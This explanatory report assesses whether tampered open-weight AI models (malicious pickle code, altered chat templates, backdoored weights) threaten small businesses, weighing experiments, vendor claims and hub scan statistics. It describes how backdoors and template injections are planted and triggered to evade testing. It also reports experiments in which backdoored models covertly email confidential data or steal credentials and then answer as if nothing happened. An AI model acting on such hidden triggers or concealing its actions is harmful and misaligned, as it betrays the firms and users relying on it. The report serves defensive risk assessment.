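# Are tampered or backdoored open AI models a practical threat to ordinary businesses?

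## What an open model consists of and where it can be altered

An open model, also called an open-weight model, is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Most people get open models from a model hub, a public site where anyone with an account can publish a model and anyone can download it. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

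A stranger can also download a model, alter it and publish the result. A tampered model is an open model that someone has altered to harm its user. Some contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular condition, called the trigger, appears in the input or the surroundings, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. The payload is whatever the tampered model does once someone loads it or the trigger appears. Researchers have built many such models in laboratories and found malicious files on public hubs. How much an ordinary firm should worry depends on how a model gets from the hub to the firm's machines and who handles it along the way.

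### From the hub to a working system

A property management company with thirty staff might want a model that reads tenants' emails and drafts replies, but prefer not to send those emails to an outside AI company. An IT contractor would then choose a well-known open model and go to Hugging Face to download it.

The contractor's file may well come from someone other than the company that trained the model. Developers usually release weights at full precision, which makes them too big for an office computer. Volunteers then round the numbers to shrink the file and publish the results as quantised copies. The usual format is GGUF, which packs everything needed to run the model locally into a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories (the folders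 in which publishers keep models). GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantised copies on the site. Hugging Face's documentation gives a single command that downloads one of these community copies and starts it in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

The developer and the volunteer are not the only people who could have changed the file. Siddiq and colleagues describe three routes for an attacker, who can copy a good model and upload an altered version as an improvement, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or swap the file on its way to the user, for instance on a mirror site or in a stored local copy. They are writing about the program code that accompanies models, but the same routes would work for any other part of the download. The hijacked account is the hardest for a careful contractor to guard against, because checking the publisher's name doesn't help.

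A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, and a harmful set looks like a harmless one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists some ways a backdoor can get in. An attacker who controls the training can upload the backdoored model. An attacker can also plant poisoned text on web pages and wait for someone else to train a model on it, or an honest person can train a model further on a data set without knowing that it contains poisoned examples. In the last two cases, the publisher is also a victim.

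Opening a model file can be dangerous in itself, depending on the format. The popular PyTorch library saves models by default in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so a pickle file that should contain only weights can also run commands when opened. Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent this. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* describes the format as a short header followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute. GGUF also stores data without loading instructions.

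*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), using nearly the same popularity cut-off, found them in 9.3%. The older count included models of every age, while the newer one covered only repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures don't show how much overall use has fallen. New publishers seem to have mostly stopped using pickle, but old pickle files stay online, often next to a safetensors version of the same model, and people still download them. The property manager's GGUF file avoids the problem, but a firm that wants an older model for recognising objects in photographs may still encounter it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and displays the functions that each pickle file imports, but its *Pickle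 Scanning* page warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

A model's weights need a program to run them. For common designs, that program is a standard library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. For new designs, the publisher often supplies its own Python files, which the library runs only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The publisher's code can then do anything the user's account can do. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The share is small but includes some famous models. Their example of the setting in use is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that some of the safer formats only shift the problem of trust, because the code for the model's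 architecture must then come from somewhere else.

The standard libraries also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in versions of Transformers before 5.3.0. A tampered settings file could make the library download and run an attacker's code.

The next component is the chat template, which few users know exists. A language model only continues a stretch of text, so this small program turns the messages in a conversation into one long text, with markers showing who wrote what. The text usually also includes a system message, which tells the model how to behave. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives a harmless example in which the system message contains an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate. The user, who has typed nothing about pirates, asks how many helicopters a human can eat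 in one sitting, and the model replies in pirate dialect that the answer is none.

A GGUF file contains the template, a program that runs every time someone uses the model and can include conditions. Fogel and colleagues altered templates so that they checked the user's latest message for a certain phrase and, if it was there, inserted an instruction ahead of anything the business had told the model. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and did not alter the weights. Anyone who can republish the file can do this. With the Ollama command, the system by default picks a template from a list of common ones, based on the one in the file, but the owner of the repository can supply a different template, a system message or other settings as separate files.

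Some downloads also involve an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. A specialist might publish one that makes a general model better at lease agreements. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* shows an adapter that can be stored in 6.3 megabytes. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that the loading software automatically recognises an adapter, reads the name of the base model from the adapter's settings, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. The firm then depends on both the adapter's publisher and the publisher of whichever base model the adapter's author chose.

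The last component is the set of tools the model can use. If the model only drafts replies for a person to read, it produces only text. If the contractor lets it search the tenant database and send email, it becomes an agent, a model that acts through tools. The tools usually don't come with the download. The firm connects them itself, so it limits what a hidden instruction or a backdoor in the weights could reach.

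### Three kinds of tampering

In a blog post on research by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft divides a language model into weights and code and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. The chat template fits this division badly because, although it is code, a backdoor in it does harm through the text it feeds to the model. Separating tampering into three kinds makes more sense.

Malicious code may sit in a pickle file or in the Python files that accompany the weights. It runs on the computer when someone opens or loads the model, so it can steal passwords before anyone has asked the model a question. This is ordinary malware distributed with a model, and it doesn't depend on the model working.

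The template adds instructions to the model's input, and the model follows them as it would a legitimate system message. The instructions are plain text, so someone who opened the template and knew what to look for could see them.

Altered weights also act through the model, but the attacker has trained or edited the behaviour into the numbers, so there is no line of text to find.

These kinds of tampering overlap slightly. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw in one popular program, since fixed by its maintainers, that let a template run code on the host computer. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one kind often does nothing for the others. The safetensors format, for example, is "safe" only in the sense that opening a file runs no code, but the file can still contain backdoored weights.

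### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues give a precise definition of a backdoor in the weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output *y* given an input *x*. A backdoored model has two such distributions and switches between them:

$$
p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

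*T* is the trigger. The baseline distribution *p_b* is how the model normally behaves, and the target distribution *p_t* is the behaviour the attacker wants.

The same formula describes template backdoors exactly. Without the trigger, the altered template produces text identical to the clean one's, so the model receives the same input. For backdoors in the weights, the formula is only approximate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In one very small model, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

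The formula shows why ordinary testing seldom helps. A firm tests a model on the kind of work it wants done, and unless those tests happen to include *T*, it sees only *p_b*. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. If the contractor tests the model with 500 requests, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is about 0.5%. If the firm then sends the model 1,000 requests a day for 250 working days, that chance is about 92%. The numbers are invented, but any short test before a long deployment has this problem.

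Guessing the trigger is no better, because modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note allows over 10²² different five-token triggers. Partial triggers sometimes work, which improves the odds, but not enough to make blind guessing sensible. A tester who hits the trigger must also notice its effect, which is harder when the model gives a slightly wrong figure in a reply to a tenant than when it replaces the answer with a fixed insult.

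Fogel and colleagues describe the choice of trigger as a balance between avoiding detection in testing and appearing in ordinary use. A string of random characters will survive any test, but no tenant or employee will ever type it, so the attacker must find a way to send it to the model, perhaps in an email. A common phrase, such as "please answer precisely", one of the phrases Fogel and colleagues used, needs no such help but is more likely to come up in testing. Studies of backdoors usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Because this rate covers only inputs that already contain the trigger, a business cannot tell from a rate of 90% how often the trigger would come up in its own work.

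### What would make the threat practical

An ordinary business here means a firm that has no machine-learning security team and is not a likely target of spies. The property manager, a dental practice and a regional wholesaler all count, but a defence supplier or a large bank with its own specialists does not. Nobody at an ordinary business is going to read through a chat template, and download counts may be the only sign of safety anyone checks. But an attacker is unlikely to build a backdoor especially for one of these firms. An attacker who reaches one is probably targeting many firms at once, with a trigger and a payload that have to work at firms the attacker knows nothing about.

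For tampering to be a practical threat to a business like this, five conditions must all hold:

1. A tampered model is where the firm looks for models.
2. The firm deploys it.
3. The payload runs.
4. The payload reaches something of value, such as money, passwords or customer records.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The probability of harm is the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. If each condition had an even chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time. The real probabilities are surely far from even, and they are probably correlated, since a firm that takes a model from an unknown uploader may also fail to monitor its network.

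Most evidence bears on only one or two of the conditions. A count of malicious uploads on a hub bears only partly on the first, because it can include files that nobody finds or wants, and those are not where the firm looks. Laboratory studies such as the one by Fogel and colleagues start with a victim who has already downloaded the file, so they assume the first two conditions are met and test the third and part of the fourth.

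The kind of tampering also matters. Malicious code meets the third condition almost automatically once the file is opened on an unprotected machine, and the fourth depends on what that machine can access. A backdoor in the template or the weights takes effect only when its trigger appears. Even then, if a firm uses the model only to draft replies and a person reads each one before it is sent, the payload can do little more than put something false or harmful into a draft.

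## Three views of how serious the danger is

Most people who write about tampered models agree that the attacks work, but they disagree about which kind of tampering matters and how worried a firm should be. Some consider backdoors in the weights an urgent danger. Others see the danger as ordinary malware that arrives with a model. A third view, that ordinary firms have much bigger problems, is probably common, but hardly anyone has defended it in print, and nearly everyone who has written about the subject sells something related to it.

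### Backdoors in the weights as an urgent danger

The argument starts with how cheap it is to plant a backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports planting the same one in five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM for about $30 in computing costs. The models repaired faulty code correctly, but whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line that stood in for an attack. Mada, who worked alone, concludes that firms should not trust a model just because its output on a few samples looks right. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells a security platform that can run on open models inside a customer's own network, so its customers are likely to ask about backdoors.

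A backdoor in the weights is also hard to find. An expert with enough time can work out what an ordinary program does by taking it apart. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can yet do this with a model. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools that check code for security flaws, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes an independent blog about AI, makes nearly the same point. He writes that without the training data, nobody can show that an open model won't put backdoors into the code it writes.

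Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that agents make the danger urgent. If the bad behaviour is in a model's weights, "where you run it doesn't save you", contrary to the common assumption that a model is safe on the firm's own machines. Kaplan trained a very small model to act as an assistant at a drug company. When a researcher mentioned confidential data, the model used a dummy email tool to send the data to an outside address, then gave a normal, helpful answer that didn't mention the email. Kaplan compares such an agent to an employee who has the firm's data and tools but has never had a background check. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do on a firm's computers.

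Kaplan's trigger was part of the researcher's ordinary work. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg's trigger was the phrase "summarize today's meetings", which made the model send its agent software commands to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. Goldberg's company, Chaos Labs, sells risk-management tools.

The large security companies are working on the same problem and sometimes describe it more calmly. In February 2026 Microsoft called tampering with code "a well-understood security risk" and poisoned weights "a more subtle challenge". In November Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), some of whom belong to the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems to test them before outsiders do, described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned training data and poisoned models could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Four days later, CrowdStrike's *Supply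 Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before a firm deploys them. Verma and Patel of the security company Trend Micro, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, call hidden backdoors and tampered supply chains a "growing, under-recognized threat". Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell security software, and Microsoft also offers open models to its cloud customers.

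Pillar Security's warning sounds similar but is about chat templates. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) compares a GGUF file to an ".exe", an ordinary Windows program, because it contains a template. Fogel, who also led the template study described earlier, works for Pillar, which sells a scanner for such files. Vanta announced in November 2026 that it would buy Pillar.

The experiments show that an attack is possible, but some of these writers claim more. Mada writes that the threat has "already happened in the wild", but cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone uploaded a model that gave false answers. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running AI models, says of Kaplan's attack that "it's not a theoretical risk". Red Hat had repeated the attack on a single computer, with invented data and an email tool that only wrote to a local file. Semgrep concedes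 that there is "no public evidence" that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

### Ordinary malware in a new package

Companies that scan model files as a business tend to see the danger as a familiar one. ReversingLabs, after finding malware in pickle files on Hugging Face, called the format "a not-so-novel exploitation target". Jiang (2025), announcing that the security company Socket would start scanning models, wrote that "models themselves are software". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software, treats models "like first-class software packages". If they are right, a firm should know which models it uses, get them from known publishers and scan them, as with any other software.

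Real attacks support this position. Asaf Karas, chief technology officer of JFrog Security, says in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* that the company found "intentionally malicious models" on Hugging Face in early 2024. The most striking case, from May 2026, is described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. A repository imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. It had over 200,000 downloads and was among the most popular repositories on the site before Hugging Face removed it. The attack needed no trigger or agent, but victims had to run the script, so there were probably far fewer infections than downloads.

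The scanning companies warn that scan totals can overstate the danger. JFrog flagged roughly 100 uploads in 2024, and most looked like harmless tests by researchers or curious users, according to l33tdawg (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica story. JFrog (2025) complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model files "is not always malicious". Neither company is neutral, but both have seen many of these files. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, which now checks files on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face wants people to keep using a site full of strangers' uploads.

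People who fear backdoors in the weights sometimes cite the same totals. TWiT's *Can You Trust Downloaded AI Models?* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode on such backdoors, mentions hundreds of thousands of unsafe or suspicious issues in open models. The figure probably comes from the security company Protect AI, which counted about 352,000, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). Fogel says that Protect AI's scanner looks only for malicious code, in which case the count doesn't measure how common backdoored weights are.

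Many ordinary software packages run code during installation, so The Next Web seems to overstate the difference when it argues that models in pickle files are worse because their code runs before anyone can inspect it. A more serious problem with comparing models to ordinary software is that malware scanning does nothing about backdoored weights. Getting a model from its original developer still helps, because the firm then has to trust fewer strangers.

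### A small danger beside the usual ones

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* argues against what it describes as a common belief, that open models pose little risk because anyone can run them offline. It is much harder to find a named person who has argued that a small firm should worry about phishing, stolen passwords and malicious software packages rather than tampered models.

A few people have expressed similar views. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates in about 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026 and found a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". Hodgkinson works for Splunk and used its data-analysis software for the sorting. The finding covered only templates and is now out of date. In November 2026 the security site malspark found five tampered GGUF models on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT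 Inside the Model File* (2026).

Others defend Chinese models in particular. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* calls their technical security problems "fundamentally the same" as those of American models. Arcee, an American company that itself makes open models, says Chinese models are not inherently dangerous, according to AInauten's *Arcee, a US open source AI lab, says Chinese models are not inherently dangerous*. Neither claim compares tampered models with phishing.

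Companies that distribute models have also played down particular warnings. Fogel told Hugging Face in June 2025 that its site showed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could hide an altered template in another file. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, told Fogel that users are responsible for choosing trusted models. Both companies would have more work if they accepted the complaint. But their replies concern who should deal with an attack and don't address how likely one is.

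Few named people argue that the danger is small, but this is weak evidence against the view, since someone who holds it has no product to launch and little reason to write about it. The following case is a reconstruction from base rates and attackers' incentives, and none of the people above has made it in this form.

Known attacks through models are rare compared with the number of models. A malspark scan of about 3.27 million repositories found five, which had 2,428 downloads between them. By contrast, The Next Web reports that Koi Security checked all 2,857 AI agent add-ons on the sharing site ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Attackers seem to have found add-ons more worthwhile. The comparison is rough, though, because malspark's scan covered templates and hidden files and couldn't have found a backdoor in the weights.

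Attackers also have easier ways into a small firm than a tampered model. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers repeatedly tampered with a backup program so that its users received malware. A dental practice is far more likely to have backup software than a downloaded language model. Firms that write software face other attacks that don't need a tampered model either. The Next Web describes how attackers took over PyTorch Lightning, a package for building AI systems, for 42 minutes and used it to steal passwords and other credentials. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm that struck in June 2026 when a developer opened a contaminated project folder. Afterward, 73 of Microsoft's code repositories went offline within 105 seconds.

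The $30 in Mada's experiment also covers only the computing. An attacker must then publish a model that people prefer to the original, wait for a firm to install it, and hope that the trigger comes up and that the firm has connected the model to a useful tool. A phishing email requires none of this and works on firms that have never used AI. A criminal who wants money has little reason to choose a backdoor that might go off months later, because an attacker who can persuade someone to run a download can steal passwords immediately, as the makers of the fake OpenAI release set out to do.

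The November discoveries suggest that attackers aren't quite that predictable, though. Three of malspark's five models contained a template with instructions for agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", a very common phrase. So some attackers do want to work through the model, at least when a few lines of text are enough. Even a danger much smaller than phishing can justify ten minutes' care, especially if getting the model from its original developer costs nothing.

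### Where they disagree

Each company tends to recommend what it sells. Kaplan concludes that firms must watch what agents do, and Origin sells software for watching them. Red Hat recommends its own platform, and the scanning companies recommend scanning. This is a reason to discount their descriptions of how serious the danger is, but not to doubt the experiments, since Kaplan published the code and Red Hat could reproduce the result.

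The disagreements that remain fall under the five conditions for a practical threat.

| Condition | What people disagree about | What would raise concern | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tampered model is where the firm looks | Whether attackers have put backdoored weights into models that firms want | A criminal's backdoor in the weights of a popular model | A scanner of proven accuracy finds nothing in the most downloaded models |
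| The firm deploys it | Whether small firms use strangers' copies | A survey finds many small firms running them | A survey finds that nearly all use a supplier or the original developer |
| The payload runs | Whether a trigger can come up at work but not in testing | A backdoor passes a firm's own tests and then goes off in normal use | Backdoors usually fail after someone shrinks or retrains the model |
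| The payload reaches something of value | How much access firms give downloaded models | Many small firms let them send email or run commands unsupervised | Most firms use them only for drafts |
| Nobody stops it in time | Whether ordinary security would notice | Standard office security misses the theft in a realistic test | Standard office security blocks it |

The first row causes the most trouble, because people read the lack of public cases so differently. Suppose someone starts with a probability *p* that criminals are already using backdoored weights against businesses. Let *d* be the chance that, if they were, somebody would have exposed a case by now. After hearing of no cases, that person's probability should fall to

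$$
p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}
$$

With a starting probability of 20%, someone who puts *d* at 90% should end up at about 2%, while someone who puts it at 10% should still be at about 18%. These invented numbers illustrate how two people can agree on all the evidence but disagree about the danger because they disagree about detection.

Kaplan offers a historical reason to think *d* is low. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency, shipped in trusted products for about seven years. Researchers showed in 2007 that it could contain a backdoor, but it took leaked documents in 2013 to suggest that it did. However, an intelligence agency can keep quiet for years. Criminals have to turn their access into money, which creates victims who look for the cause. Those victims may blame something else, but *d* is probably much higher for attacks on ordinary businesses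 than for espionage.

A confirmed case of a firm losing money to a backdoor in a model's weights would weaken the arguments of both the sceptics and the scanning companies, because the firm could have scanned everything and still been harmed. If researchers and automated programs turned out to account for nearly all downloads of malicious models, the scanning companies would have less reason to warn ordinary firms.

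The fourth condition also depends on whether an attacker can guess which tools a firm has connected. Kaplan avoided this problem by supplying the email tool. Goldberg used an existing agent program unchanged, which is closer to what a real attacker would face. If many firms use the same few agent programs, attackers can train their backdoors for those. If a backdoor worked in programs its maker had never seen, the sceptics would lose one of their better arguments.

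Some of the disagreement arises because people have different firms in mind. If, for example, 2% of small firms ran a stranger's copy of a model and one in 500 of those suffered an attack through it each year, the average yearly risk across all small firms would be one in 25,000, which is easy to ignore next to phishing. The risk for firms that ran such a copy would be 50 times higher.

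## Malicious code and hidden instructions shipped with models

Criminals have attacked users of open models by putting malicious code in the download or altering the chat template. Nobody has yet caught a criminal using a backdoor in the weights. Malicious code is the older method, and attacks that use it are easier to count because a researcher can load a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

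### How loading a model can run code

A pickle file can run commands because it names the functions that Python should call while rebuilding the stored object. In a legitimate model file, these functions turn stored numbers back into blocks of weights. Python doesn't check whether the functions have anything to do with a model, so an attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system.

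The command runs while the file is still loading, so the file doesn't need to contain a working model. In March 2026 Hugging Face hosted what looked like a version of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's open models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that such a model should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, meaning the victim's computer connected to the attacker's server and waited for commands. The file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished its check.

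ReversingLabs found two earlier pickle models that also opened reverse shells, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The security company Rapid7 found pickle files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely.

Newer software blocks many of these files. PyTorch 2.6 and later load pickles by default in a restricted mode that blocked the pickles in one recent attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the restricted mode on a collection of pickle models in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), it also blocked 96 of the 254 harmless ones, or 38%. They point out that such limits may lead users to switch the protection off.

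The safetensors format avoids pickle's problem because it contains no instructions to carry out. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loading program also rejects any file unless the weights listed in its header fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end. Programs that run GGUF files, by contrast, read the parts listed in the header and ignore whatever comes after them, and in November 2026 an attacker used that space.

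Safetensors protects only the weights file, and the same repository can also contain Python files. If the user has turned on trust_remote_code, the library loads the Python files named in a settings file, and their code can run before the library reads any weights. This gives the publisher about as much power as a pickle file does. The main difference is that someone could read the Python files first, though an ordinary firm's contractor is unlikely to do so.

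Leaving trust_remote_code off hasn't always been enough either. The Transformers flaw mentioned earlier let an attacker's code run during an ordinary load even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). Careful organisations had relied on that setting when they examined unfamiliar models. Digregorio and colleagues describe a similar flaw from early 2025 in Keras, another library for building AI models. It let a file in Keras's supposedly safe format run code even in the library's safe mode.

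The safety of a file format depends partly on the program that opens the file, and on whether anyone updates that program. A small firm that set up a model as an experiment may still be using the version of the program it first installed.

### How a chat template adds text the user never sees

An altered template can place an attacker's instruction above the firm's own when a certain phrase appears. In the property manager's case, the instruction might be to include a link to a fake payment page in replies to tenants. The person using the model would see the tenant's email and the reply, but not the combined text given to the model.

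The attack works because developers train models to follow instructions in that position. It doesn't depend on a software bug or on confusing the model.

Fogel and colleagues measured how reliably this attack works on 18 models from seven families, with about 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The altered template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They asked each model 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the altered one, in each case with and without the trigger phrase.

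With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Using only the trigger phrase or only the altered template changed this by less than two percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Many of the wrong answers would be hard to notice. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a model with the clean template correctly answered that he should enter the priesthood, but with the altered template and the trigger it answered that he should become a doctor.

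In another test, the template contained an instruction for models to insert a link chosen by the attacker. They inserted it in 90% of triggered cases when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page wouldn't display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never inserted it without the trigger.

Stronger models were often easier to exploit. Among Meta's Llama models, the smallest answered 19.2% of the triggered questions correctly, and the largest only 0.2%. The pattern isn't perfect, since the small Qwen3-4B still got 67.6% right. Fogel and colleagues don't claim that better instruction-following is the cause. But a firm can't expect to avoid the problem by choosing a better model.

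The program that runs the model made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the results differed by less than 5% on average from those with llama.cpp alone. This is to be expected, because all four programs run the template before passing any input to the model.

Results for agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving banking, travel and office software, the triggered template achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's better result was mostly accidental, because in most of the failed attacks it either focused on the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning. On a second set of tasks, Mistral-8B followed the attacker's instruction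 83% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B did so 33.5% of the time, and it chose the attacker's tool in about 17% of cases even without an attack.

The researchers also gave a shopping agent a trigger made of words that normally appear on a checkout form, so nobody had to type an unusual phrase. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the larger tests, however, the researchers added the trigger to the request themselves, so those success rates don't show how often the trigger would appear in a real office.

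Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's scanners checked one of these models and raised no warning. The scanners look for malicious code, and the template contained only ordinary text and conditions.

The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. LM Studio answered the same day and left the checking to users. Hugging Face took a week to decide and called it a display issue, but did not rule out considering a change later. Neither company had committed to a fix by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

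LM Studio's position might be fair to a programmer, but most users have never heard of what they are expected to review. Hugging Face's answer dealt only with part of the problem, because the altered template would work just as well if the site displayed it correctly. Both companies could say at the time that nobody had seen a criminal use the method, but a case was found about 17 months later.

### How many malicious models the scans found

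Several research groups have searched Hugging Face for malicious models. Zhao and colleagues published MalHug, the oldest of the scans below, in 2024, and Ali and Case summarise it. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT, which loads each file and monitors it for actions a model should not need. Ali and Case's ModelShield works similarly but also runs the model after loading it. The malspark scan, which Düzgün reported, examined templates and looked for hidden data without running anything.

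| Scan | What it covered | What it looked for | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | More than 705,000 models | Suspicious code in model files and data-loading scripts | 91 | 13 |
| RE-MOAT | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | Harmful actions during loading | 23 | 29 |
| ModelShield | 105,000 models uploaded from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | Harmful actions during loading or use | 41 | 39 |
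| ModelShield, continued | 224,164 models, up to 19 August 2026 | The same | 105 | 47 |
| malspark | 3,273,389 repositories online on 26 November 2026 | Harmful templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 5 | 0.15 |

The highest rate is about 300 times the lowest, but this doesn't mean that Hugging Face became 300 times safer between August and November. Most of malspark's 3.27 million repositories contain no GGUF file, so they couldn't have contained the kind of hidden program it was looking for. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories in the scan at 226,310, which gives a rate of 2.2 per 100,000. This rate covers only templates and hidden programs, because malspark wasn't counting malicious pickle files.

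The unit of counting also differs, since Digregorio and colleagues counted files and a repository can contain several. They started with 88,789 files from 40,162 repositories, then left out those that needed extra software to load and those above 16 gibibytes. They didn't test what happened after loading, so they could have missed code that runs only when someone uses the model.

Timing also affects the counts. ModelShield examined recent uploads, sometimes within hours of their arrival, whereas malspark recorded what was online on one day. A low count on a single day is compatible with a steady supply of short-lived attacks. Hypothetically, if attackers uploaded 100 malicious models a year and each stayed up for three days, a search on a random day would find fewer than one on average.

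Template attacks may also be new. Hodgkinson searched about 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026 and found no malicious templates. At the rate malspark found in November, a search of that size should have turned up three or four.

#### Tests and live attacks

The biggest problem with these figures is deciding what counts as malicious. JFrog found in 2024 that many suspicious uploads are harmless tests. Ali and Case checked ModelShield against a collection that contained 84 files other researchers had labelled malicious. When they ran the files, 23 did nothing harmful. Sixteen of these only printed a message, and others created files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Digregorio and colleagues reclassified 21 files in the same collection as harmless because their definition of malicious requires an attempt to compromise the computer. Part of the collection came from repositories also used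 in the MalHug study, so MalHug's 91 models probably include some harmless tests.

The stricter scans have a similar problem. Ali and Case confirmed that all 41 of their first finds took harmful actions, such as starting a command shell or connecting to an outside server, but they describe only two as real-world malware. One was the false Qwen2 model, and the other was a fake adapter that sent information about the computer and its user accounts to outside servers. The code in both worked, but both repositories had "test" in their names, so even these may have been trial runs.

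Counting only those two gives a rate of about 1.9 per 100,000. The continued scan found two more live samples among its 105 malicious models, for a total of four in about 329,000 models over both periods, or roughly one in 82,000. For a firm trying to gauge criminal use of the site, this is a better estimate than 39 or 47 per 100,000, though four cases are too few for much precision.

Counts of scanner warnings are much less reliable. Ali and Case ran four static scanners, which inspect a file without running it, on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. Taking the warnings at face value would put the share of malicious models at nearly 6%, about 70 times the confirmed 0.08%.

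ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. If ModelShield missed the same share elsewhere, the first scan's rate should be about 62 per 100,000 instead of 39. That estimate is based on only eight files, and the missed ones don't seem very dangerous.

A more worrying gap for ordinary firms is that ModelShield and RE-MOAT can miss code that works only on Windows, because both run on Linux, the usual system for AI servers. Most office computers run Windows, and both the fake OpenAI release from May 2026 and the hidden program that malspark found were made for it.

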